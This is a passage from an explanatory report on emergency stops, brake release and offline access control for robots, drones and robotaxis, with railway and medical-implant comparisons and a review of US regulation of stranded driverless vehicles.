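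A bystander is unlikely to know any of this. If a moving part is likely to jam, the EU regulation requires the manufacturer to supply devices and tools for freeing it safely. The instructions must explain these, and a sign on the machine should too, where possible. The sign matters most for a robot on a public street, because bystanders won't have the manual.

### Legged robots and humanoids

Unlike a wheeled robot, a walking robot falls over when a category 0 stop cuts its power, because its motors must keep correcting its balance. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). The knees would probably buckle and change the fall, but the robot could still land on somebody standing within 1.7 metres of it.

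A controlled stop is safer if there is time for it. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot has two emergency stop settings: one cuts motor power immediately, and the other lets the robot settle on the ground first. A humanoid could kneel or sit in the same way. A controlled stop takes a second or more and depends on working software and sensors, which may have failed. Keeping the power on so that the robot remains standing, as in category 2, also depends on software and sensors, and it exposes anyone beside the robot to a sudden movement.

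When a humanoid's hand is crushing someone's arm, cutting the power may be the fastest way to end the grip. Makers might argue that an emergency stop is the wrong tool for such robots, because ISO's standard exempts machines on which it would not reduce the risk, but that argument is weak in this case. A better design might offer both a controlled stop and an immediate one, though a frightened bystander would then have to choose between them, which conflicts with the principle that nobody should need to consider the effects before pressing an emergency stop.

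Anyone pressing a button on the robot's chest has to stand where the robot may fall. A wireless button avoids this, but only staff are likely to carry one.

Existing machinery law is hard to apply to these robots. The EU regulation requires that machines be stable enough not to fall over in use and that no moving part fall when the power supply fails. A humanoid that collapses without power seems to break the second rule if its limbs count as moving parts. Its maker could try to meet the rule with joints that lock or a backup battery with enough charge for the robot to sit down.

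ISO has been developing a standard for this class of machine, ISO 25785-1, since 2025. It is meant to set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which includes legged robots and wheeled ones that balance. Because it concerns industrial robots, it would not set requirements for a humanoid on a public pavement, where nobody has trained the people nearby or kept them at a distance.

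A humanoid on the ground is awkward to move. Unitree's G1, one of the smaller models, weighs about 35 kilograms, and larger humanoids can weigh twice as much. Without power, the limbs may swing or fold and trap fingers. Before moving the robot, a helper should make sure it won't try to stand up again.

### Drones

A drone with several rotors crashes if its motors stop in the air. ELROB limits drones at its trials to a height of 30 metres and a weight of 250 grams, unless the team has a special permit. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that lost power at 30 metres would hit the ground after 2.5 seconds at 24 metres per second. Its energy on impact would be about 74 joules if it weighed 250 grams and about 590 joules if it weighed 2 kilograms. The weight limit therefore provides much of the protection that an emergency stop provides on the ground.

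A drone that has lost its link or developed a fault has several alternatives:

| Response | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and wait | Battery power and a position fix | The battery runs down |
| Return to the launch point | Enough battery, navigation and a clear path | A collision on the way |
| Land where it is | Working motors and control | People, traffic or water below |
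| Flight termination | A separate way to cut the motors, ideally with a parachute | An uncontrolled or barely controlled fall |

Flight termination brings a drone down, usually by cutting its motors, to keep it from reaching an airport or a crowd. It should work independently of the autopilot, because the autopilot may be what failed. A parachute slows the fall but needs some height to open, and wind can carry the drone onto a road.

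EU product rules require common classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or end the flight with less danger to others. A person on the ground normally can't choose which of these the drone does. A police officer can use Remote ID to locate the operator, but not to send commands to the drone. DARPA's underground contest included a mixture of robots, and its rules made a sensible compromise by allowing 30 seconds between the stop signal and the required halt, which would give a flying robot time to land.

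A drone that has landed is usually easy to free because it is light. The helper's main concerns are propellers that might restart and a battery damaged by the impact.

### Delivery robots and the people who help them

Delivery robots on pavements are small enough for passers-by to push, and people often do. Researchers from Vienna's technical university studied what happened when Starship's robots got stuck in snow in Tallinn. On the street, they saw people stop to free the robots without being asked. They also discussed whether this help amounts to work for the company.

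A group from Carnegie Mellon University found similar behaviour during a trial of Kiwibot's delivery robots in Pittsburgh in 2021. The researchers watched the robots on public pavements and interviewed people who met them. They saw passers-by help immobilized robots, but also saw robots distract people and get in their way. Many residents knew little about the robots and made up their own explanations of the robots' purpose.

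Both studies are good evidence that strangers will help a robot. They can't show how often a stuck robot gets help, because neither followed a whole fleet for long, and people may become less willing to help once the robots are familiar. People who walk past a stuck robot also give researchers much less to observe than people who push it.

Critics object that the companies save money by relying on this help. It can be worth a lot to a company even though each helper gives very little time. If each robot in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 needed a one-minute push twice a day, passers-by would contribute about 33 hours of labour daily, the equivalent of four full-time workers. A company that had to send its own staff would also pay for their travel, which would take far longer than the push. Defenders can reply that people also help strangers with pushchairs and stalled cars, and that nobody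 has to stop. But a pushchair's owner isn't running a business that depends on regular help, and people who can't get around the robot have little choice.

Helpers also take a risk, because a robot whose wheel comes free of the snow may drive off while someone is still holding it. DARPA's five-second warning before movement would help, as would a sensor that stops the motors when someone lifts the robot. A label could show where to push and what not to lift.

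The consequences are more serious when a robot blocks someone who can't step around it. In 2019, a student who uses a wheelchair reported that a Starship robot in Pittsburgh had stopped on the kerb ramp and left her stuck in the road as the lights were changing. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood, California, showed a Serve Robotics delivery robot getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter before the two collided.

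An emergency stop would not have solved the first problem, because the robot had already stopped and the student needed it to move. A release handle is of little use to somebody who can't reach it or push hard, so the robot should keep ramps clear and back away when someone approaches. It should be able to do this with its own sensors, even if it has lost its connection.

Emergency crews have met the same hesitation. In the 2025 fire truck case that Tandon and colleagues list, a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing the road and delayed the crew. A firefighter could probably have pushed the robot aside, but only after getting out of the truck. Here, too, a stop command would have been counterproductive, because the crew needed the robot to move.

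Rules for robots in public places are still at an early stage. ISO 4448 is a planned series on "public-area mobile robots", which include delivery and cleaning robots on pavements. Its first part, a technical report published in 2024, is an overview with no requirements. The wider project covers topics such as how robots should behave around pedestrians, signal what they are about to do and use the kerb. For stranded robots, the most useful additions would be a common brake release and a weight above which every robot must have towing or lifting points, as ELROB already proposes for its trials.

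## Deciding who may take control when the machine is offline

An emergency control that anyone can use is open to misuse, but one that needs permission from a server stops working when the connection fails, which is when people at the scene are most likely to need it. Robotaxi companies mostly accept the risk of a failed connection, since responders can't drive the cars away until company staff authorize it.

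Xie and Lin interviewed firefighters about their steering device. The firefighters have to be in their vehicle within 90 seconds and reach any resident within ten minutes, so they considered even a five- to ten-minute wait for a company crew too long. The students concluded that responders should take control directly at the car, and that the car should never overrule them. But this would give the same authority to a thief with a stolen identification tag.

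### Emergency access to medical implants

Doctors face the same conflict with pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which they adjust by radio. Before emergency surgery, they have to switch off a defibrillator so that it doesn't give the patient an unnecessary shock. An attacker with the same equipment could change the settings to harm the patient. *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, by Denning, Fu and Kohno, notes that an implant can hardly tell a doctor from an attacker.

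One proposal for medical implants is a "Cloaker", a small device that the patient wears, for example on the wrist. While the patient wears it, the implant responds only to approved equipment. If emergency staff remove it, or if it breaks or runs out of power, the implant responds to everyone. The Cloaker's designers rejected the idea that a clinic should request credentials for each case, because a foreign clinic that can't reach the patient's doctor might be unable to perform a life-saving operation.

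*Emergency Aware, Non-invasive, Personalized Access Control Framework for IMDs*, a paper on medical implants, warns that attackers may fake an emergency to gain control. A robotaxi that let anyone take over whenever it lost its connection would have a similar weakness, because a thief could block the signal.

*Balancing Security and Safety*, by James, Schmitt and colleagues, reviews the main ways to give doctors emergency access to medical implants and concludes that none maximizes safety, security and accountability at once. Each leaves the remaining risk with a different party. If being nearby is enough to get access, the patient bears the risk, because anyone close by can change the implant. Emergency codes make doctors liable for how they use them. Approval by the manufacturer creates a clear record but causes delays and needs a connection, as with robotaxis. The review did not measure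 these delays, and it presents its claims about hospital work as deductions from other research.

A car can verify a digital signature in a fraction of a second, whereas implant designers avoid power-intensive cryptography because the battery has to last for years. The check also matters more for a car, because a stolen car can kill bystanders.

### Stop, release and drive

Emergency access can be limited to some of a machine's functions. James and colleagues give the example of a magnet that switches a pacemaker to a fixed rate. Doctors can use it immediately, and it exposes only a small part of what the device can do. Designers of vehicles and robots could likewise separate three powers.

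| Power | What a person can do with it | Main danger if misused | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt the machine and hold it still | A blocked road or trapped passengers | None, if the control is a button on the machine |
| Release | Free the brakes so that people can push or tow it | The machine rolls away, or someone removes it | None for a light robot, a key or card for a car |
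| Drive | Move it with its own motor | Theft, or a deliberate or accidental crash | A personal credential and a low speed limit |

The Gothenburg firefighters' wishes fit this division. From them, Xie and Lin derived a requirement for a "freeze" function that immobilizes the car immediately and is separate from the driving controls.

Opening the doors should require separate permission. A rescuer may need to get in quickly, but if the stop button also unlocks the doors, an attacker can press it to reach the passengers.

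### Six checks that work without a server

In an offline check, the machine uses data it already stores to verify someone's authority without contacting a server. Revoking a stolen credential is hard because the machine can't get an alert about the theft.

| Check | Stored in the machine | What the person presents | Withdrawal while the machine is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared physical key | The shape of the lock | A key | Someone has to change the lock |
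| Printed code | The code | The same digits each time | Someone has to enter a new code at the machine |
| Time-based code | A secret number and a clock | Digits that change every 30 seconds | Each code expires, but a stolen secret keeps working |
| Signed card or phone | The issuer's public key and a list of withdrawn cards | A certificate and a new signature | The certificate expires |
| Proof of nearness | The permitted distance | A reply by short-range signal | There is nothing to withdraw |
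| Open access with an alarm and a log | A record of each use | Nothing | There is nothing to withdraw |

### Shared keys and printed codes

Many fire departments already carry shared keys that let them take control of lifts. A similar key could open a mechanical brake release on a robotaxi. It would work with a dead battery, and a firefighter could turn it while wearing gloves.

If every vehicle used the same key, one lost or copied key would fit them all, and the lock wouldn't record who had used it. If changing a lock took 15 minutes, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 750 hours of work. The company also couldn't change a stranded car's lock until a crew reached it, and by then the crew could drive the car away. A shared key is therefore acceptable for releasing the brakes but not for driving.

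A printed code is cheaper, since the company only has to put it in the instructions for first responders. It is also easier to leak, because one shared photograph can expose it to thousands of people. Separate codes for each car would limit the damage from a leak, but responders would need an up-to-date list of every code. Printing each code on its own car would let anyone in the street read it.

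In their paper on the Cloaker, Denning and colleagues rejected printing an implant's key on a card because a patient might lose or damage the card in an accident. Some security researchers suggested tattooing the code onto the patient instead. For *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues presented this idea to heart patients, and six of the 11 who gave usable answers disliked it. A tattooed code is also hard to withdraw. A code printed on a vehicle is easier to replace, but not while the vehicle is stranded without a connection.

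Codes are also harder to use under stress. James and colleagues cite research suggesting that people make more errors and act later in an emergency when they rely on credentials they rarely use.

### Time-based codes

Many banks and websites use codes that change every 30 seconds. The customer's device and the bank's computer share a secret number. Each combines it with the current time in the same calculation, so both get the same six digits without communicating. Cars could do this too, each with its own secret number.

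A code that the car can check offline would solve the problem of taking control of a current robotaxi when only its modem has failed. An officer could phone the company, whose staff would check who was calling and read out the code for that car. The officer would then type it in. The company would still control who drives, but the method would fail if nobody answered the phone or the officer had no signal either.

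A code is hard to guess. If the car also accepts the codes just before and after the current one, a random guess has a 3 in a million chance of working. If the car pauses for a minute after every five wrong attempts, someone who keeps trying for an hour has about a 0.1% chance of getting in. A permanent lockout after five wrong codes would protect better against guessing, but it would let any vandal lock out the fire department.

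The clocks must also agree. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by up to about two seconds a day, so a car that has been offline for a few days will still accept the right code, but one whose clock has reset after a power failure will reject it.

To avoid the phone call, the company could give responders a device that calculates the codes. The device would have to contain every car's secret, or a master secret for deriving them. A thief who got into the device could unlock any offline car until someone replaced the secrets, so it would have most of the drawbacks of a shared key.

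### Signed cards and phones

With a signed credential, each responder has a personal card or phone containing a secret key and a certificate. The certificate, signed by an authority that the car trusts, such as a state agency, states who the holder is, what they may do and when the permission expires. The check has four steps:

1. The car sends the card a random number.
2. The card signs the number with its secret key, which never leaves the chip, and returns the signature and certificate.
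3. The car uses the authority's public key to verify the certificate, then uses the public key in the certificate to verify the card's signature.
4. The car checks the expiry date, its list of withdrawn cards and whether the certificate covers the requested power.

The random number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier exchange is useless. The car contains no secret that would help someone who took it apart. The log also records which card was used, but not whether the right person was holding it. A PIN would make a stolen card harder to use, but officers might forget it under stress.

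If the certificate on an officer's card lasts 24 hours and the officer renews it at the start of each shift, a thief could use a stolen card for at most a day, even on a car that has been offline for a week. The car would also refuse any card that was on its list of withdrawn cards when it lost the connection. At 8 bytes per card, a list of 10,000 cards takes up 80 kilobytes, so a car could download an update every few minutes.

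If an earthquake kept fire stations offline for two days, every responder's short-lived certificate would expire, probably while stranded cars were blocking the streets. Week-long certificates would avoid this, but a thief could also use a stolen one for up to a week. An authority could instead issue week-long permission to release the brakes and day-long permission to drive, so that crews could still push cars aside after the driving permission expired.

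The method also fails if the card reader has no power, or if a crew from another state has cards signed by an authority the car isn't set up to accept. Anyone who steals the authority's signing key can issue valid cards to anybody. The authority therefore needs to keep that key on well-protected equipment and have a second key ready that cars already accept.

### Nearness and open access

A car can measure how far away a card or phone is by timing its reply to a radio signal. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, so if the reply arrives 20 nanoseconds after the signal, not counting processing time, the device is no more than 3 metres away. Relaying the signal to a device further away would delay the reply. Simpler systems use a weak signal and assume that only a nearby device can receive it. Denning and colleagues warn that attackers often find ways to extend the range of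 such signals, or may leave their own equipment near the target.

In patient interviews by Denning and colleagues, the nearness device was the only one of eight designs that nobody disliked, although just three of the 11 patients liked it. Some appreciated that a conscious patient implicitly consents when a doctor holds the device against the body. A stranger standing next to a robotaxi has no such consent from its passenger. On a busy pavement, dozens of people may be near enough to pass the test, so nearness is very weak evidence of authority. It is more useful when combined with a signed card, because it stops someone across the city from using an officer's card.

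With open access, the machine accepts commands from anyone but sounds an alarm and records what happened. The log can include the time, location, action and camera pictures, and the machine can upload it once the connection returns. Open access never locks out a genuine helper, but an alarm can't physically stop anyone. Denning and colleagues raised the same objection to implants that only beep when someone changes their settings. The log deters misuse only if police can identify the person and think the case is worth pursuing.

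### Radio-stop in Poland

For many years, Polish railway staff have been able to trigger the emergency brakes of trains within several kilometres by sending a radio signal called radio-stop. The equipment on the trains applies the brakes without verifying who sent the signal.

On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody misused the signal in north-west Poland and mixed it with recordings of the Russian national anthem. About 20 trains stopped, and services resumed within hours, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that further misuse on 29 August halted 25 passenger trains in four regions, with an average delay of seven minutes.

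Most misuse has had little to do with international politics. The head of an association of Polish security managers told Industrial Cyber that the railway had recorded several hundred cases a year, which it had long treated as hooliganism. The signal can make trains brake but cannot change track signals or routes. According to the head of the track operator, quoted by Radio Kraków, dispatchers contact the driver immediately, and if the alarm is false, the train continues within minutes. The railway can tolerate so much misuse largely because trains can resume so quickly. The same misuse would be far more expensive with a robotaxi that needed a crew to restart it after every press of a button.

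The track operator said in 2023 that passengers had been safe. But Poland's internal security agency (ABW), in *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, said that a man had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year and that this created a risk of a major disaster. Both may be right, since a single emergency stop is usually harmless, but hundreds of them make a rare accident more likely.

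One of the two suspects arrested in August 2023 was a police officer. If the signal had required a signed card, some police officers might well have had one. Credentials can keep outsiders from using a control, but catching an insider requires a log and someone who reads it.

The replacement, a digital radio system called GSM-R, has been slow to arrive. Testing on one of Poland's main lines was due to begin only in August 2026, according to RailwayPRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line*. GSM-R also has its own risks. A transport specialist told Industrial Cyber that trains also brake when they lose their GSM-R connection, and that each control point serves many more trains than a single radio-stop signal can reach. According to a German study from June 2026, summarised in RailMarket's *Study warns of ERTMS cyber risks*, GSM-R is one of the main sources of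 cyber risk in European train control.

### The American end-of-train device

A radio command that only applies the brakes can still be dangerous. Many American freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that reports to the locomotive and can apply the brakes at the rear. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (July 2025) that the device does not properly verify where its commands come from. An attacker nearby could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail.

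CISA knew of no public case in which anyone had exploited this weakness, but it affects every version of the protocol. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, plans no software fix because the fault lies in the shared standard. The railways intend to replace the equipment. Makers of driverless vehicles could avoid the same expense by agreeing on a way to verify radio commands before they build the receivers into thousands of cars.

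Both railway cases suggest that an open stop should be a button on the machine instead of a radio command. A person has to walk up to each car to press its button, while one transmission can stop every vehicle in range. A radio stop is still useful for a car that nobody can catch. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Waymo carrying a passenger drove through the cones around roadworks on a highway near San Francisco and sped up, and that police followed it. A police car with an authenticated transmitter could have signalled it to pull over.

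### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that anyone could disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to the expansion of Waymo and Cruise, published a video demonstrating the method. KQED watched two masked people put a cone on a driverless car, which switched on flashing orange lights and stayed where it was.

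A car has good reason to stop when an unexpected object is on its hood, so the companies couldn't simply remove this response. The cone protests also show that people can stop the cars without a stop button, and standing in front of a car works too. A button would add some misuse, mainly by people who wouldn't have bothered to find a cone, but it would be more reliable for somebody trying to prevent an injury.

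People have also used this caution for harassment. In November 2026, Denver police were investigating a man who had been trapping Waymos and throwing cartons of eggs at them, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

### Passengers in a stopped car

Passengers in a stopped autonomous car may be unable to drive away from an attacker. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and screamed at its three passengers for about six minutes. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that the passengers called Waymo's support staff, who told them to stay in the car. No passenger could take the wheel, and the company did not move the car remotely. The car drove off by itself when the attacker stepped far enough away. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann,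 2026) describes another act of vandalism that left a passenger in serious danger.

A stop button that anyone can press would make such attacks easier, because the attacker wouldn't have to keep standing in front of the car. One remedy could be to limit each stop to two minutes, after which the car would move away slowly if its sensors found the path clear and the passengers asked it to. Anyone with a genuine reason could press the button again. The time limit should not apply after a collision, because the sensors may miss a person trapped underneath, as in the Cruise crash.

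Some passengers feel safer without a driver. When five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to open its doors, the passenger thought a human driver might have panicked and told him to hand over his wallet or phone. Knowing that the cameras were recording also reassured him. The doors stayed locked, which is another reason to keep the door control separate from the stop button.

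### Theft and false markers

Xie and Lin proposed a 15 km/h limit for manual driving. At that speed, a car has about an eleventh of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, so it would be much less dangerous as a weapon. If the car also stopped after 500 metres unless the company let it continue, a thief could drive it for only two minutes at that speed, but a responder could still clear a junction. Someone could still load the car onto a truck, as they could with an ordinary car.

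An offline check at the car limits a thief to one vehicle at a time, but an attacker who took over an operations centre might reach the whole fleet. *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement by Senator Markey warning that hostile actors could physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". A Tesla executive told the same Senate hearing that nobody can access the core system for steering and speed from outside the vehicle. But Tesla staff can drive its cars remotely at low speed, so this can hardly mean that no outside command can move a car.

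An attacker can use a false marker to deceive the helper rather than the machine. A sticker over the genuine QR code could connect a police officer to someone pretending to be the company. A copied radio message could describe a car as switched off when it is about to move. Responders can protect themselves by calling the number stored in their dispatch system and comparing the licence plate with the vehicle number in the message. A digital signature can't protect a printed label, but it helps with live radio messages if it covers the current time, because the helper's app can then reject an old recording.

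For this reason, no marker should persuade a responder to skip the wheel chocks.

### Police powers and privacy

A credential that lets a police officer move a stranded car could also let the officer take its passengers somewhere. *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Law-Breaking Riders Straight To Police* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Waymo took two teenagers who had broken the law to a California police department. In what is apparently the same case, IBTimes Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic* reports that Waymo had contacted the police about underage drinking and toy guns in one of its cars, and that officers detained two 15-year-olds.

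The company was involved in that case and could have refused, but an officer with an offline driving credential would not need to ask anyone. Limiting the drive to 500 metres would prevent most of this misuse, since that is far enough to clear a road but rarely far enough to reach a police station. The car could also tell its passengers about the takeover, let them leave and give them a copy of the log entry.

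The log raises a privacy problem. To deter misuse, it has to record who pressed a button or used a card, and the cameras will also capture people walking past. Privacy advocates already question how Waymo reviews footage from its cars and alerts the police, according to IBTimes Australia. A company could keep these recordings encrypted in the car, upload them only after somebody uses a control, and delete them after a month unless there is a complaint or an investigation.

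Status markers can also reveal too much. If a car constantly broadcasts how many people are inside, anyone with the app can look for a passenger travelling alone at night. The car could restrict this information to devices with a responder's certificate, or start sending it only after a crash.

### Area lockdowns

Controlling every car in a city gives someone far more power than controlling one. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) examines how governments could use driverless vehicles to keep people at home. It warns about this use and suggests safeguards.

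Goodall's main example is the search for the Boston Marathon bomber in April 2013, when the governor asked people in the area to stay indoors. Compliance was voluntary, and in a later survey 91% of Massachusetts residents approved of the government's actions. But estimates of the economic loss ranged from about $240 million to $333 million a day. A resident found the suspect in a boat only after the request had ended.

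A compulsory lockdown of human drivers would be far more difficult. Boston has about one police officer on duty for every 634 residents, while the usual ratio for controlling crowds is one for every 100. The city would therefore need about six times as many officers. If most cars drove themselves and had no steering wheel, the government could close roads in the cars' digital maps, interfere with their communications or rely on the cars to obey traffic cones. Two companies accounted for 99% of driverless miles in California in 2023, so officials might need the cooperation of only a few firms.

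In a lockdown, there would be too few remote drivers to get everyone moving again. Goodall estimates that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each car rarely needed help. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment, and all of them might need a remote driver at once.

Goodall recommends that elected leaders make such decisions instead of police commanders, and seek voluntary cooperation first. Any order should cover the smallest possible area for the shortest possible time, make exceptions for medical emergencies and essential workers, and expire unless renewed. California's emergency geofencing law already requires officials to state an initial duration, but it doesn't limit the size of the area.

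The danger grows with the number of vehicles that one command can reach. Offline credentials are hard to use for a lockdown because an officer has to visit every car. A command sent through the companies needs stronger safeguards, such as a second official's approval for orders covering large areas and a public record of every order.

### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows why it can make sense to leave the stop button open but restrict driving. The figures compare the harm that genuine uses prevent with the harm that misuse causes, in arbitrary units per year for one fleet.

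| Control | Benefit of genuine uses | Cost of misuse | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open stop button | 20 × 50 = 1,000 | 2,000 × 0.3 = 600 | Gain of 400 |
| Open driving control | 60 × 10 = 600 | 30 × 100 = 3,000 | Loss of 2,400 |
| Driving control with credentials | 48 × 10 = 480 | 1 × 100 = 100 | Gain of 380 |

With the credentials, 48 of the 60 genuine drives still go ahead. The other 12 fail because, for example, an officer has forgotten the card or the reader has no power. Those failures add a loss of 120 units, but the credentials prevent 29 of the 30 misuses, which avoids a loss of 2,900 units.

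The next table shows how far one number would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse each result.

| Result | Number of misuses | Cost of each misuse | Genuine uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open stop button becomes a loss | More than 3,333 | More than 0.5 | Fewer than 12, or worth less than 30 each |
| Open driving control becomes a gain | Fewer than 6 | Less than 20 | More than 300, or worth more than 50 each |
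| Driving with credentials becomes a loss | 5 or more | More than 480 | Fewer than 10, or worth less than about 2 each |

The result for the stop button is the most fragile. A misuse cost of 0.3 may be a fair average for a prank that delays traffic for a few minutes, but one serious crash into a stopped car could cost 400 units and cancel the whole gain. On a fast road, where such crashes are more likely, the button might do more harm than good. The car could reduce this risk by pulling onto the shoulder before it stops, but it can't know whether someone pressed the button because a person is in immediate danger and it needs to stop at once.

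Requiring credentials for the stop button would shut out most people who need to stop a machine urgently, because they are bystanders without a card and emergency crews take minutes to arrive. Even if credentials prevented nearly all misuse, they would beat the open button's net gain of 400 units only if they kept more than 40% of its genuine uses, or at least nine of the 20. Keeping 80% would raise the gain to about 800, but if responders made only three of those 20 stops, a button restricted to them would prevent just 150 units of harm.

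For driving, open access would be better only if each misuse did less than about 4 units of harm instead of 100, or if there were no more than two misuses a year. A speed limit and a 500-metre range would reduce the harm, but probably not by that much, because even a slow car can crush someone. The case for credentials also depends on the single remaining misuse being an ordinary one. If someone stole the authority's signing key and used it on five cars in a year, the gain of 380 would become a loss.

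## Who clears the road, and how the arrangements are tested

A police officer who can take control of a stranded car can clear a road quickly. But when an officer moves the car, the company doesn't have to send its own crew, and cities and companies disagree about who should do this work.

### The dispute over roadside assistance

San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, held a hearing on 2 March 2026 about the December 2025 blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the Department of Emergency Management, testified that police officers and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars. According to Futurism, she said officers had to help clear cars from at least four intersections during the blackout by calling Waymo, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves.

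Waymo replied that first responders had asked for the ability to switch off the driving system and move its cars, but that it does not want responders moving them to become the default. At the hearing, one of its managers said 1,000 San Francisco responders had taken its online training. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that the company still expected responders to do roadside assistance and was only offering to train them better.

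City officials and Waymo both think the company relies too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to SFCTA. But responders still need to be able to do it, deputy fire chief Patrick Rabbitt explained. Firefighters can ask Waymo to move a car remotely, KQED reports, but they can't always reach the company, and its staff sometimes can't move the car.

Training helps in those cases, but it doesn't add company crews, and it takes responders' time. In slides for Oregon's legislature, Waymo reported more than 375 training sessions in 2024.

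Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks did most of the work of clearing stranded cars during the blackout, and responders moved only a few. The city's complaint is therefore mainly about the time its staff spent on hold, waiting beside cars and driving around them.

Emergency crews also respond to calls about passengers who fall asleep in robotaxis. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If a passenger doesn't respond to remote staff, company procedures often require a call to 911, and crews may have to treat the case as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of these passengers needed to go to hospital. Bryant Walker Smith told the publication that local governments are heavily subsidizing automated driving, and that companies have less reason to solve a problem when somebody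 else deals with it.

Cities also send police to human drivers who break down or fall asleep, so some of this work is an ordinary public service. But a human driver can often help push the car or steer while others push, and one person's breakdown doesn't strand hundreds of other cars at the same time.

### What 60 stranded cars would cost

If the police had cleared 60 cars during the blackout, with two officers spending 15 minutes on each, the work would have taken 30 officer-hours (60 × 2 × 0.25). That total depends heavily on the time per car. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, reports that the officer who moved the Waymo near Redwood City in 2025 took about 30 minutes. The Austin officer took about a minute and a half.

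| Case | Officer-hours |
|---|---|
| 60 cars, two officers, 15 minutes each | 30 |
| 60 cars, one officer, 30 minutes each, as near Redwood City | 30 |
| 60 cars, one officer, 1.5 minutes each, as in Austin | 1.5 |
| Two to four cars, two officers, 15 minutes each, closer to what happened in the blackout | 1–2 |

None of these figures includes travel or time on the phone. At an assumed $100 per officer-hour, even 30 hours would cost the city only $3,000. The timing is a bigger problem than the money. To clear 60 cars in three hours, ten officers would have to do nothing else, on an evening when the city was receiving far more emergency calls than usual. The city could bill the company afterwards, but that wouldn't make ambulances or patrol cars arrive any sooner.

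### The federal letter

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The agency called a car's failure to recognise an emergency scene a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system performs inadequately even though nothing has broken. It rejected the argument that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", told developers to concentrate their resources on the problem, and announced meetings with them by the end of the month.

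The letter deals with how cars behave around emergencies. It doesn't require companies to retrieve stranded cars, and it doesn't set a time limit or mention lost connections. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail, but that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company. The agency had not opened a safety investigation into the issue.

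Binding federal rules may follow. In *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA says it is drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017 and has started work on national performance standards. It is also changing its vehicle standards so that companies may no longer need individual exemptions for unconventional designs, which could put more vehicles without steering wheels on the road.

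### Texas

Texas has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, according to The Texas Tribune, so Austin could not set its own rules after the shooting in March 2026. Senate Bill 2807, a state law passed in 2025, introduced statewide permits. Companies that operate automated vehicles commercially have needed authorization from the state's motor vehicle department since 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

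TxDMV's *Automated Vehicle Application System* (2026) requires applicants to certify that each vehicle complies with traffic law, carries a recording device and insurance, and can reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails. Applicants must also certify that they have filed a plan with the state police explaining how emergency crews should deal with their vehicles. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 such plans from 16 companies, so a Texas officer may have to know many different procedures.

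Nothing on the list requires a company to send a crew or clear the road within a set time. The minimal risk requirement does little to keep traffic moving if a vehicle can satisfy it by stopping in the middle lane. Since June, members of the public have been able to report serious safety concerns through TxDMV (*Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026), but filing a report doesn't itself get a stranded vehicle removed.

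### How California's SB 1246 changed

California went further with SB 1246, a bill by state senator Dave Cortese. Companies previously had no legal duty to provide help at the scene when their vehicles crashed or blocked a road, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, but most of its new duties don't apply until 1 July 2028.

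The final law is much weaker than the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analysed in April. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the signed text, but the summary above it still includes requirements that lawmakers had removed.

| Subject | April 2026 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a blocked lane | Within 5 minutes if the car can drive, or 30 if it needs a crew or tow truck | No deadline |
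| Company technician | At the scene within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch, with guidelines on arrival times to follow |
| Emergency steering wheel | Required in commercial driverless vehicles | Not required |
| Remote staff | At least one for every three robotaxis | Enough to respond immediately, with no fixed ratio |
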